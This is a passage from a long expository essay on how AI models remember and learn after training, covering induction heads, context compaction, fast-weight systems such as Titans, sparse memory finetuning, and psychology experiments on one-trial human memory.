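So the format is less of a distinction than it seems. The practical advantage of context is that its records stay separate and the network can read them selectively.

### How training produces in-context learning

A language model learns to look things up in its context because doing so helps it predict text. The best-understood mechanism for this is the induction head. Each layer of a transformer runs many separate attention calculations, called attention heads. An induction head is one that finds the previous occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it.

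Suppose a text contains "a grey tarn" and the word "grey" appears again a page later. A head in an earlier layer has already added information to the vector for "tarn" showing that "grey" came before it. The induction head uses the new "grey" as its query, finds the key that records "preceded by grey", and returns "tarn" as the likely next word. This works after one occurrence of the phrase, even with a word that was never in the training data.

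Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improves sharply. Their evidence that the heads cause the improvement was strong for small models and mostly indirect for large ones. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested the heads' role in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle of the list. They then measured the probability the model gave to each of the other words, averaged over 5,000 shuffles.

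The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave the highest probability to the word that had come right after the repeated one, while Llama showed almost no preference. The researchers then switched off induction heads, starting with the strongest. Mistral gave this word a probability of 4.3 per cent with one head off and 1.4 per cent with 100 off. In Qwen, the probability fell from 0.42 to 0.02 per cent. Switching off 100 other heads usually raised it. Bajaj and colleagues also had Llama and Qwen repeat lists of 14 letters after seeing examples, and switching off induction heads again harmed performance more than switching off random ones. This is good evidence that induction heads matter for recalling a sequence. More abstract tasks also seem to depend on other mechanisms, in which a model forms a compact vector that represents the task.

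Whether a network learns to use its context depends on its training data. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind trained transformers on sequences of Omniglot characters with labels. A network could memorise each character's label in its weights or read it from earlier in the sequence. It learned to read from the sequence when the data were bursty, meaning that a character appeared several times in one sequence and then not for a long while. Having a very large number of characters, most of them rare, also helped. Language has both properties. A word like "tarn" might occur ten times in one document and in no other, so a network has little chance to learn it in its weights and will predict it better if it uses the earlier text.

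When all the characters were equally common, the conditions that improved in-context learning made the network worse at storing labels in its weights. A single network could do both well when a few characters were common and many were rare, roughly as with words. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, didn't learn to use the context when trained on the same data.

An external store also depends on the network's ability to use information in its context, because retrieved records are placed there. In *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), networks learned to use records retrieved from other training examples only if they also practised using information from elsewhere in the same example.

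### Comparisons with human episodic memory

Because context holds particular events in order, several researchers have compared it with episodic memory. They mostly look at the contiguity effect, in which remembering one event tends to bring back others that happened close to it in time. After recalling "coin" from a list, people often recall a nearby word next, somewhat more often a later word than an earlier one. *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (2022) describes the effect over minutes in the laboratory, over hours in people who received a list by phone during their day, and over much longer periods in memory for news events.

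An influential explanation is the contextual maintenance and retrieval model. It assumes that the mind has a state that changes gradually as things happen:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the state at step $i$, $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what the new item contributes, and $\rho$ and $\beta$ set how much of the old state remains and how much the new item changes it. Neighbouring items share most of their state, so recalling one partly restores the state that leads to the other. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) finds a close parallel between the steps of this model and those of an induction head. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) reports that trained transformers contain heads that recover the context of an earlier moment much as this model of human memory does.

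The parallel is weaker in the models' output. After people recall a word, they are most likely to recall one close to it in the list, and the chance falls off gradually in both directions. In the experiment with 500 words, Bajaj and colleagues found a sharp peak at the next word in most models and nearly equal probabilities for almost all the others. This looks more like reciting a list than remembering an occasion. A person who recalls the colleague's remark about the tarn may also recall who else was in the room just before it. Induction heads provide the next word, and other parts of the network have to provide the other details of the occasion.

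### Notes, compaction and saved files

Every context has a maximum length, so developers have found ways to carry information from one context into another. In the simplest, the model writes notes, and the software running the model saves them and inserts them into later contexts. Andrew Lampinen, in the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, says that most chat platforms now have some form of this. Another way is compaction, which replaces the old context with a summary and the original instructions. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 among the models that use it. A third way is to keep the full text in files and let the model open the parts it needs.

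Compaction has a weakness that Patel noticed when Claude Code undid its own optimisation, which is that the summariser has to select what to keep before the next question is asked. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) points out that summaries can lose details nobody expected to need, such as numbers. It reports that passages selected for relevance to the question can work as well as the full history with only 5 per cent of the text. The losses also build up. According to *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, models struggle to retain important information over many rounds of summary.

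The best evidence that these methods can still work is *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared three ways for two models to do long tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software. In the first, the model kept its whole history in the context. In the second, it wrote a summary and started afresh whenever the history reached a set length, at most 36,000 tokens. In the third, it summarized and started afresh after every action. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

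| Model | Test | Whole history | Summary at a set length (best setting) | Summary after every action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 70.0 | 74.8 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 47.2 | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 84.4 | 88.8 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 87.6 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

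The figures for summaries at a set length are on the high side because each is the best of several settings. Across all settings and all six kinds of long task, the change in score ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 5.6. More surprisingly, the models did about as well with a summary after every action (last column) as with the whole history, even though the largest context in a typical task was then only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

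Belcak and colleagues also tested models on questions about very long documents. The models either took in the whole document or kept it in a file and read parts of it with ordinary commands. Reading selectively was never more than 0.4 points worse, and on one test it was 40 points better.

These results partly support the view. They suggest that good management can make up for a short context, but they also undercut the hope Amodei places in longer ones. Much of the remembering also depends on files. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses a coin many times and may later have to report a particular toss. A summary of limited length will eventually lose some of the outcomes, so they propose saving every message where the agent can look it up. This is an external store with separate, addressable records, much as Gallistel would recommend.

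Another approach is to train a model to manage its own context. InfoQ's *Context Language Models* (2026) describes models from researchers at Meta, MIT and the University of Washington that edit their context without fixed rules for summary and retrieval. It reports substantial gains in performance and efficiency.

Patel's main objection to Amodei was that programming is a special case, because the code serves as an external memory and few other jobs have one. Amodei replied that this supports his point, because if a model can get everything it needs by reading the code, reading has replaced months of learning on the job. Both are right about programming. The tests by Belcak and colleagues don't settle the matter for other work, because in most of them the information was in files or the model could look it up. Patel's counterexample is his video editors, who gradually learn his taste and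 his audience's. He told Amodei that models do a "seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips from a transcript, but that he can't help them improve as he would an employee. Nobody has written down most of what the editors learn, so a model can't read it.

### Cost, crowded contexts and the end of the session

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a context would have to hold to replace on-the-job learning. A million tokens cover about half an hour of computer screen recording, and eight months would take 10 billion. If only text is counted, what an office worker reads and thinks comes to about 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. Epoch AI found that context lengths had been growing thirtyfold each year, but that growth has since slowed. Its example of a long context was the million tokens of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and the longest in a list that Belcak and colleagues published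 in November 2026 was 1.05 million.

One reason is that long contexts take a lot of computation and memory. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so later tokens take more computation. On three open models, Belcak and colleagues found that generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a maximum context of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. The model also has to store keys and values for the earlier tokens. In the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), a model with 1.9 billion weights needed 24 gibibytes to store the keys and values for 128,000 tokens, about seven times as much as its weights would take at the same precision. A compressed form of attention reduced this to 6.3 gibibytes. Amodei considers these demands an engineering problem, and a reduction of this size suggests that he is at least partly right.

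Models also use long contexts less well than short ones. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* cites findings that accuracy depends on where the relevant passage appears in the text, and that many models can't make full use of the length they officially accept. Epoch AI mentions a test in which models running a vending-machine business sometimes fail badly and lose large sums long before their context is full.

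The softmax formula shows one way this can happen. Suppose one stored key matches the query perfectly, with a score of 1, all the others score 0, and the scores are multiplied by 10. Among a thousand irrelevant items, the right one gets 96 per cent of the attention, but among a million it gets 2 per cent. This illustrates why a memory that can store everything may still return the wrong thing. It doesn't predict how a real model would behave, because a real model can learn a sharper scale and has many heads. Amodei gave another reason, that a model may have trained on shorter contexts than the ones people use it with. Training on longer contexts would help with that but would be more expensive.

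A model also loses its context at the end of a session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person can't form new lasting memories. But the transformer architecture doesn't require this loss. A company could save the keys and values from a conversation and load them again the next day, and Lampinen's essay mentions methods for compressing them and combining those from different texts. The company could at least keep Ana's fact until Tuesday, either in this form or as a one-line note.

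The harder problem is learning that builds on itself over a long time. Lampinen's essay gives the example of a mathematician who learns a new concept faster because of the hundreds already learned. A model can often learn a new task well within a context, but there is no general recipe for carrying the benefit over to later tasks, and its context can't hold unlimited notes or saved records. Dorovatas and colleagues add that a model with frozen weights can't adapt to fundamental changes in the world or in its users' needs.

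A supporter of the context view could reply that well-organised notes also build on each other, and that people advanced mathematics for centuries using books. But those people's brains changed as they read. A model working for years in a field invented after its training would have to interpret every new note with the same weights, and keep looking up things that an expert would already know. No experiment described here ran long enough to show whether that is a serious handicap. Lampinen thinks that notes, retrieval and occasional training on the results might together be enough, but that something more fundamental might have to change, because natural learning has no sharp boundary between the present context and everything before it.

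## The view that weights can learn from single experiences with better update rules

Some researchers think a network could build expertise as people do, by changing its existing weights rather than by keeping notes. They consider weights an adequate memory and attribute the difficulty to freezing them after training or updating them with a crude rule. Richard Sutton is the best-known defender of this view. "All learning is continual," he said in an interview with Sequoia Capital. "It's not a special phase." In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning.

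### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed start from the "big world hypothesis" that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. In a notice of Javed's talk on the subject, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023) adds that such an agent cannot represent the best way to behave. It must rely on approximations, and the best approximation depends on its situation. Similarly, a traveller who can carry only one sheet of paper does better to redraw it as a good map of each new city than to carry a poor map of the whole continent.

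Faster computers may not change this. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Javed and Sutton's argument that the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. It also describes a rival hypothesis that the best models will converge on an accurate picture of reality. An agent trained in a simulator built from that picture should then manage in the real world without further learning. This might be true of physics, but Ana could not have learned from any simulator what the reception in her building calls its grey tags. Some updating after training is therefore unavoidable, though it may not have to happen in the weights, because saving a note is also an update.

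Sutton and Javed want to learn from each experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data, which they expect to save a great deal of computation and energy. They blame the usual update rule for making this hard. As The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* reports, they object that it spreads the blame for each error over all the weights, so the network absorbs noise along with real patterns. Their remedy is to give each weight its own step size (learning rate) and to learn the step sizes too. Sutton's 1992 algorithm IDBD does this for a single layer:

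$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i \qquad\qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + e^{\beta_i}\,\delta\,x_i$$

Here $\delta$ is the target minus the output, $x_i$ is the input to weight $w_i$, and $e^{\beta_i}$ is that weight's step size. The number $h_i$ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight, and $\theta$ is a small constant. The step size grows if the new correction has the same sign as the recent ones, because the weight has been moving too slowly, and shrinks if the sign keeps flipping.

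With good step sizes, one trial can be enough. The two-weight unit that forgot about ordinary lifts would have kept that knowledge with a step size of 0 for its first weight and about 2.8 for its second. But IDBD needs many examples to find good step sizes. In Sutton's original test, only five of twenty inputs mattered, and their effects changed from time to time. After thousands of examples, IDBD's error was less than half the error from using the best single step size. MAML also needs long training before it can learn quickly.

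Oak Lab has extended the algorithm to neural networks under the name NetworkIDBD. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk on the design behind the company, describes a system in which every weight has a step size of this kind. Widely used training methods such as Adam also adjust the step size for each weight, but Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) object in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* that these methods use a rule of thumb that ignores how the changes affect the objective.

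### Loss of plasticity

Simply leaving training switched on doesn't work, because a network that trains for long enough on changing data gets worse at learning. Sutton and his colleagues call this problem "loss of plasticity". It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image networks on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats from houses, after 250 passes through 1,200 training pictures. The networks classified up to 88 per cent of new pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a one-layer network, or worse, although the tasks were no harder. Many of the units in such networks had stopped responding or had become near-copies of each other, and some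 weights had grown very large.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a little fresh randomness to ordinary training. After each example, the program does the following:

1. It makes an ordinary gradient step.
2. It updates a score for how much each unit contributes to the next layer.
3. Every so often, it resets the unit with the lowest score. The unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become zero.

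The score $u$ is a running average:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.3. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02 contributes only 0.06, so the program would replace it first. Because a new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, it doesn't affect the network's answers until training finds a use for it. The program also protects it from replacement for a set number of steps. Replacements are rare. In one experiment, the program replaced about one unit in the last layer, which had 512, every 200 steps.

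Continual backpropagation kept the image networks learning well for 5,000 tasks. In a second test, a network learned 100 kinds of object, five more at a time. With ordinary training, it ended 5 per cent less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation removed this deficit. In a third test, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked well until the first change and then got worse and worse, whereas a version with continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights kept adapting. The penalty alone also helped in many cases, and so did adding a little noise to all the weights.

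This is strong evidence that long training damages ordinary networks and that having weights doesn't make the damage inevitable. It is much weaker evidence for Sutton's claim that ideas like these make forgetting "totally curable", because the network never returned to old tasks in the first test and kept practising the old kinds of object in the second. The tests also don't show learning from a single trial, since each picture in the first test appeared 250 times.

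### Fast weights and the delta rule

A different approach uses fast weights, which change with every new token. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed them in the early 1990s. The simplest example is the key-value table $M$, which adds each new item to the old ones and so can't replace an outdated one. If Ana's reception moves from the first floor to the third and the key stays the same, the table adds the two values and returns 4 instead of 3.

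The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced in 1960, first checks what the memory already returns for the key $k$ and stores only the difference:

$$M_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{old}} + \eta\, k^{\top} (v - kM_{\text{old}})$$

The change is the learning rate $\eta$ times the key times the difference between the target value $v$ and the retrieved value $kM_{\text{old}}$. With a learning rate of 1 and a key of length 1, the memory returns 1 after the first statement. The second statement then adds $3 - 1 = 2$, so the memory returns the correct value, 3.

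This is also the ordinary gradient step for a single layer, so overlapping keys still interfere, as they did with the two lifts. Hou and colleagues describe methods that remove from each update the part that would disturb earlier tasks. But a layer with 1,000 inputs has only 1,000 independent directions in which its weights can change, and these eventually run out if every old answer has to stay exactly the same.

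### Test-time training and Titans

Test-time training means training a network while it is in use. In 2020 Yu Sun and colleagues trained an image network on each test picture before it classified that picture. The training task was to predict how far the picture had been rotated, which needs no labels. In 2024 Sun and others applied the idea to text. They replaced attention with a small network whose weights change by gradient steps as it processes the text, even after the main training has ended. For each token, the small network is trained to produce the value from the key. If it has a single layer and takes one step per token, the update is the delta rule, but it can also have several layers and store more complicated relations.

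Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added two mechanisms. The memory $M_t$ after token $t$ is

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t \qquad\qquad S_t = \eta_t\,S_{t-1} - \theta_t\,\nabla \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The gradient at the end is the surprise signal. It is large when the memory's prediction for the new token is far from the true value, so surprising tokens change the memory most. The term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ carries part of the earlier surprise forward. Behrouz and his colleagues included it because people tend to remember what happens just after a surprising event, even if what follows isn't surprising in itself. In the formula, however, this term repeats the correction for the earlier token and doesn't make the memory store the later tokens more strongly.

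The forgetting gate $\alpha_t$ clears space by shrinking everything in the memory. If it stayed at 0.01, a stored item would shrink to half its strength after 69 tokens. The rest of the network therefore learns during training when to set $\alpha_t$ near zero and when to clear the memory, for example after a change of subject. Training also sets the starting weights of the memory and, as in ordinary attention, the matrices that produce the keys and values.

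For speed, Titans processes text in blocks and calculates every correction in a block from the memory at the start of that block. This loses some of the benefit of the delta rule. If both statements about reception fell in the same block, a single-layer memory would again return 4. The full design also has ordinary attention over recent text, which could correct the mistake.

Behrouz and his colleagues report that Titans beat transformers with the same context window and retrieved details from texts of more than 2 million tokens more accurately than the other models they tested. Their Titans models had at most 760 million weights. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, found the results hard to reproduce because the original came without code and left several design choices unclear.

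In December 2025, Sun's group published a successor with 3 billion weights. It used 128,000 tokens of text as well as full attention did when predicting the next word, and it ran 2.7 times as fast. But full attention was far better at finding a single detail hidden in a long text. One-trial learning often requires such a detail, and a model may lose it when compressing the text into a fixed number of weights.

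Most of these systems also start over with each new text. Hou and colleagues distinguish methods that adapt a model during use mainly by whether the changes persist. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a later relative of Titans, uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because what is learned typically doesn't carry over once the memory is cleared. If Ana's colleague told Titans about the tarn on Monday, it would lose the fact by Tuesday unless somebody saved the fast weights.

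### Memories that change at several speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe a transformer as a memory with two extreme speeds. Attention takes in every token, while the main weights never change after training. They propose filling the gap between these speeds with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. One block might change every 16 tokens, the next every 1,000 and the next every 100,000. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, and the slow ones hold more persistent knowledge. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still hold it and help restore part of it.

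Their full design, Hope, puts a modified version of Titans in front of this chain. This version generates its own learning rates, forgetting rates and target values as it reads, so it learns part of its own update rule. In three tests of sorting short texts into a growing number of categories, a language model with Hope's memory was more accurate than the other continual-learning methods and in-context learning. These tests measured gradual learning from labelled examples, so they don't show whether a single remark would pass from the fast blocks to the slow ones before the fast blocks lost it.

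In-Place TTT (2026) makes the idea easier to add to existing models by turning some of their ordinary weights into fast weights. Its developers report that it improved a model with 4 billion weights on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared it with other update methods, but reset its weight changes between inputs, so they could not accumulate.

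### Writing into weights that last

To keep what it learns, a model needs changes that outlast the session and don't damage its other knowledge. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reduced the damage by changing very few weights. They replaced one layer of a language model with a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. Every token uses only the few slots whose keys match it best, in this case 32 for each of four separate searches. But some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and changing those would harm everything else. The program therefore gives each slot $i$ a score:

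$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \ln \frac{N+1}{n(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the new material uses the slot, and $n(i)$ is how many of $N$ samples of ordinary text use it. With 1,000 samples, the second factor is 0 for a slot used in all of them and 6.9 for a slot used in none. A slot used in every sample therefore scores 0, however often the new material uses it. The program trains only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

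Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, such as that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. The model saw each fact in a batch of 64 rewordings. They measured forgetting on a separate set of questions:

| Method | Weights it changes | Fall in score on other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | All | 89% |
| LoRA | A small adapter that affects every token | 71% |
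| Sparse memory finetuning | 500 memory slots per fact | 11% |

All three methods learned the new facts about equally well. A gentler training rule made the first two forget less, but they also learned less. This is good evidence that much of the interference comes from sharing weights too widely. It is less impressive as one-trial learning, for two reasons. First, an ordinary model that had barely changed already scored 0.36 out of 1 on the trivia, compared with just over 0.7 after sparse training, so many of the facts weren't new. Second, the training used 64 versions of each fact. A colleague would say something only once, so a system used at work would need to generate the rewordings itself.

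Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added such memory layers to an existing small pretrained model. They had to replace three of its layers and retrain the replacements on general text before the model worked properly again. A new scoring rule, which favours slots that the new material uses unusually often, did better on one set of questions and slightly worse on another. Full training made the model worse at mathematics in both cases.

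A model can also learn to write its own rewordings. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, has a language model read a passage and write training material about it, such as a list of consequences. The system trains an adapter on this material, then tests the model on questions without showing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for material that leads to better answers. The model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before training, and 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. Adding its own material raised this to 39.7 per cent, and learning to write better material raised it to 47.0. So the wording of the training text was a large part of the problem. But when SEAL trained the model on several passages in turn, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

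Another method needs no gradient steps when a new document arrives. In 2024 Tong Chen and colleagues trained a second network to read a document and produce an adapter for a language model in a single pass. The adapted model scored 31.5 out of 100 on questions about news articles, compared with 19.5 after ordinary training on the same text. With Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2026, a language model could retrieve a hidden detail almost perfectly from texts more than four times as long as its context window. The second network needs long training first, and combining adapters from hundreds of documents without interference remains hard.

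Liu, Lu and colleagues (*In-Cell Learning*, August 2026) store new knowledge in the rounding errors of a released model. To save space, companies often round each weight to one of 16 values. If neighbouring values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, anything between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 0.4. The method trains each weight only within its own interval, so a weight that moves from 0.40 to 0.43 still rounds to 0.40. A separate file holds the changes, which an operator can subtract at any time.

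The method stored 83 to 99 per cent of a set of real facts, and the models could combine separately learned facts to answer new questions. But after five further rounds of learning, a model retained 19.3 per cent of what it had learned in the first round, compared with 84.8 per cent when each round also replayed some of the earlier material. This dependence on replay counts in favour of a separate fast memory. Each new round also taught the model less than the one before. In one run, its recall of newly taught facts fell from 76 to 38 per cent over six rounds.

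The methods differ most in how much work a new item takes and whether the change survives the session:

| Method | What it changes | Work for each new item | Old knowledge | After the session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Titans and similar systems | Fast weights | One correction per token | Main weights are safe, but older items in the fast weights fade | Lost unless someone saves the fast weights |
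| Hope | Blocks with different speeds | Corrections at each block's own interval | Slow blocks may restore what fast ones lose | Depends on which blocks the operator saves |
| Sparse memory finetuning | A few hundred memory slots | One batch of rewordings | Small losses | Kept |
| SEAL | An adapter | Writing material, then several training steps | Earlier passages suffer | Kept if the operator saves the adapter |
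| Generated adapters | An adapter | One pass through a second network | Main weights are safe | Kept if the operator saves the adapter |
| In-Cell Learning | Offsets within rounding intervals | Repeated training on a set of facts | Mostly kept with replay, mostly lost without | Kept in a separate file |

Titans can store a remark after one reading but normally loses it when the session ends. In-Cell Learning keeps facts indefinitely, but only after repeated training. Sparse memory finetuning and generated adapters come closest to storing a fact after one reading and keeping it, by isolating each change from the rest of the network. Sparse memory finetuning also finds its slots by key, like an addressable memory, although several facts can share a slot.

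### Testing a model that keeps changing

Another objection to changing weights during use is practical. Companies test a model before release, and customers rely on those tests, but the results may not hold after the weights change. Liu and colleagues consider losing this certification a bigger drawback of continual learning than the computation it requires. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark on which training language models on new tasks weakened both their ability to follow instructions and their safety training.

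In-Cell Learning makes it easy to return to the tested version of a model, but Liu and colleagues are careful not to claim that the old tests still apply to the updated one. In their own results, the model's score on a test of everyday reasoning fell by 13.7 points over one series of updates, with more than half of the drop coming after the first round. An operator who checked only whether the model had learned the new facts would have missed the drop.

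A change to the weights is much harder to inspect than a note in a frozen model's notebook, and it can affect answers on unrelated subjects. A defender of weight updates could reply that a frozen model with a notebook isn't fully tested either, because a bad note can change its behaviour, but a person can read that note and delete it. Testing also becomes more work if every customer has a separate model, because each model would need its own tests. Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory finetuning, has since co-founded Engram, a company that aims to put each team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes the founders' hope that everyone will have a model that is always training.

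An operator could limit the cost by collecting a day's lessons, training on them overnight and releasing the new version only if it passed automated tests. The model would know about the tarn when the courier arrived on Tuesday. If he came on Monday afternoon, the model would have to find the fact in its context or notes.

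## How much people keep after a single trial

The argument for a different kind of memory assumes that people can hear a word once and use it correctly the next day. Psychologists have measured how much people keep after a single trial, and the results range from nearly everything to nearly nothing, depending on what people had to learn and how the experimenter tested them.

### Thousands of pictures seen once

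The most impressive results are for pictures. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) showed five students 10,000 photographs for five seconds each, 2,000 a day. The students then looked at 160 pairs of one old and one new photograph and wrote down which looked more familiar. They chose correctly 83 per cent of the time, an average of two days after seeing the old photograph.

Guessing would score 50 per cent. If a person remembers a share $m$ of the pictures and guesses on the rest, then

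$$\text{score} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-m) \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 2 \times \text{score} - 1$$

A score of 83 per cent therefore means that the students remembered about 66 per cent of the pictures, or 6,600. With sets of 1,000, people remembered 77 per cent of ordinary photographs, 88 per cent of striking ones (such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth) and 62 per cent of words. Standing found no upper limit on the number of pictures people could remember. Each time he doubled the number shown, the number remembered grew by a factor of about 1.9.

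People need less than five seconds to remember a picture. Standing, Conezio and Haber (1970), in *Perception and memory for pictures*, found that one second per picture worked nearly as well as ten. A single glance, about as long as the eye rests on one spot, is usually too short. Endress and Potter (2014), in *Something from almost nothing*, found that people quickly forgot an object after one such glance, but after eight separate glances they recognised it as well half an hour later as they did immediately.

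In Standing's test, the new photograph usually looked quite different from the old one, so someone who remembered only "a wedding" could pick the wedding over the beach. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, therefore made the choice harder. They showed 14 people 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours, and then tested them on pairs of one old and one new picture. People chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6 per cent when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2 per cent when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. The participants didn't know in advance which details would matter, so they must have stored many.

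Brady and colleagues also estimated the least information that could produce these scores. Suppose the brain gave every picture a random code, and a person had to guess whenever a new picture shared its code with an old one. With 14,000 possible codes and 2,500 of them in use, this would happen for about one new picture in six, and half of those guesses would be wrong. The error rate would be about 8 per cent, close to the 7.5 per cent they observed. Specifying one of 14,000 codes takes 13.8 bits, and the finer distinctions need another four. At 17.8 bits each, all 2,500 pictures would fit in a file of less than six kilobytes. The brain probably stores much more, but we can't tell from the experiment how much, or in what format.

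Memory for pictures also depends on what people already know. Konkle, Brady and colleagues found in *Conceptual Distinctiveness Supports Detailed Visual Long-Term Memory for Real-World Objects* (2010) that people were still right 82 per cent of the time after seeing 16 examples of the same kind of object. But Standing mentions an experiment in which people did badly with pictures that were extremely easy to confuse. He also tested a gifted mathematician with almost no mental imagery, who remembered only about 250 of 1,000 photographs, compared with the usual 770. This is a single case, but it suggests that a person can be highly intelligent without an outstanding memory for pictures.

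### Why recognising is easier than recalling

When people choose between two pictures, the test supplies the picture, so they don't have to find it in memory. A vague sense of familiarity can be enough. In a key-value memory, this would be like searching with a query almost identical to the stored key. In recall, people have to produce the item themselves, with little to guide the search.

Standing measured both recall and recognition after a single presentation. Groups of ten people each saw or heard 200 items, spent 40 minutes writing down all they could remember (for pictures, a short description), and then took the recognition test. The table shows averages, corrected for guessing.

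| Material | Recognised, out of 200 | Recalled, out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures | 175 | 52 |
| Spoken words | 143 | 38 |
| Printed words | 135 | 25 |
| Nonsense syllables | 49 | 11 |

People recognised three to six times as many items as they could recall. The bottom row is the most relevant to Ana, because "tarn" is a nonsense syllable to her. Her task is easier because she has only one word to learn and knows what it means, but she has to recall it when a courier mentions the fourth floor, rather than just recognise it.

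Some traces are too weak even for reliable recognition. *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment* tested people about three weeks after they saw unfamiliar objects. The earlier experience made them more likely to say they recognised an object, whether or not they were right. So an experience can affect behaviour weeks later without leaving a memory that the person can use deliberately.

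### Learning to see a degraded picture

One kind of one-trial learning lasts for months. If you reduce a photograph to patches of pure black and white, most people can't tell what it shows, but after they see the original once, many can recognise the object in the degraded version.

For *One-trial perceptual learning in the absence of conscious remembering* (2021), Squire, Frascino and colleagues showed 40 degraded images to 11 healthy volunteers and five patients with severe memory loss. Half of the images were followed by the clear original and half by a clear picture of something else. In one round, the healthy volunteers could name, a day later, 59 per cent of the images that had been followed by their originals and 32 per cent of the others. The advantage was still there after an average of more than five months, though it had shrunk somewhat in the healthy volunteers.

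The effect is smaller than demonstrations with a single picture suggest. Across all participants and delays, people named about 46 per cent of the degraded images whose originals they had seen. The five-month result may also depend on more than one trial. People saw the clear picture only once, but they had tried to name the degraded one again after a day and after a week, and each success may have strengthened the memory.

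*Single-neuron encoding of rapidly learned visual information reshapes human perception* (Armendariz, Blumberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. The 13 participants said they recognised 4 per cent of the degraded images before learning and 83 per cent afterwards. But the second test was in the same session, and each image took an average of 1.8 rounds of learning, so the 83 per cent figure reflects fast learning rather than lasting memory.

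The learning is also specific to the picture people saw. According to NYU Langone's *Researchers Find Brain Mechanism Behind Flashes of Intuition*, a 2026 study found that rotating an image or moving it elsewhere on the screen partly reduced the benefit of learning, while changing its size did not. The researchers concluded that people store the visual pattern rather than an abstract idea such as the breed of a dog. They also built an image network with a separate module for stored images. After training on many pictures, it learned from one exposure about as well as people did, and better than other leading models without such a module.

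### New words in children

Young children seem to pick up words after hearing them once, a first step that researchers call fast mapping. The original experiment was less encouraging than its reputation suggests. Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, had nursery teachers use the word "chromium" for olive green in ordinary conversation with 19 three-year-olds. A teacher might point to two trays and ask for the chromium one, "not the red one", so the child could bring the right tray without learning anything about the new word.

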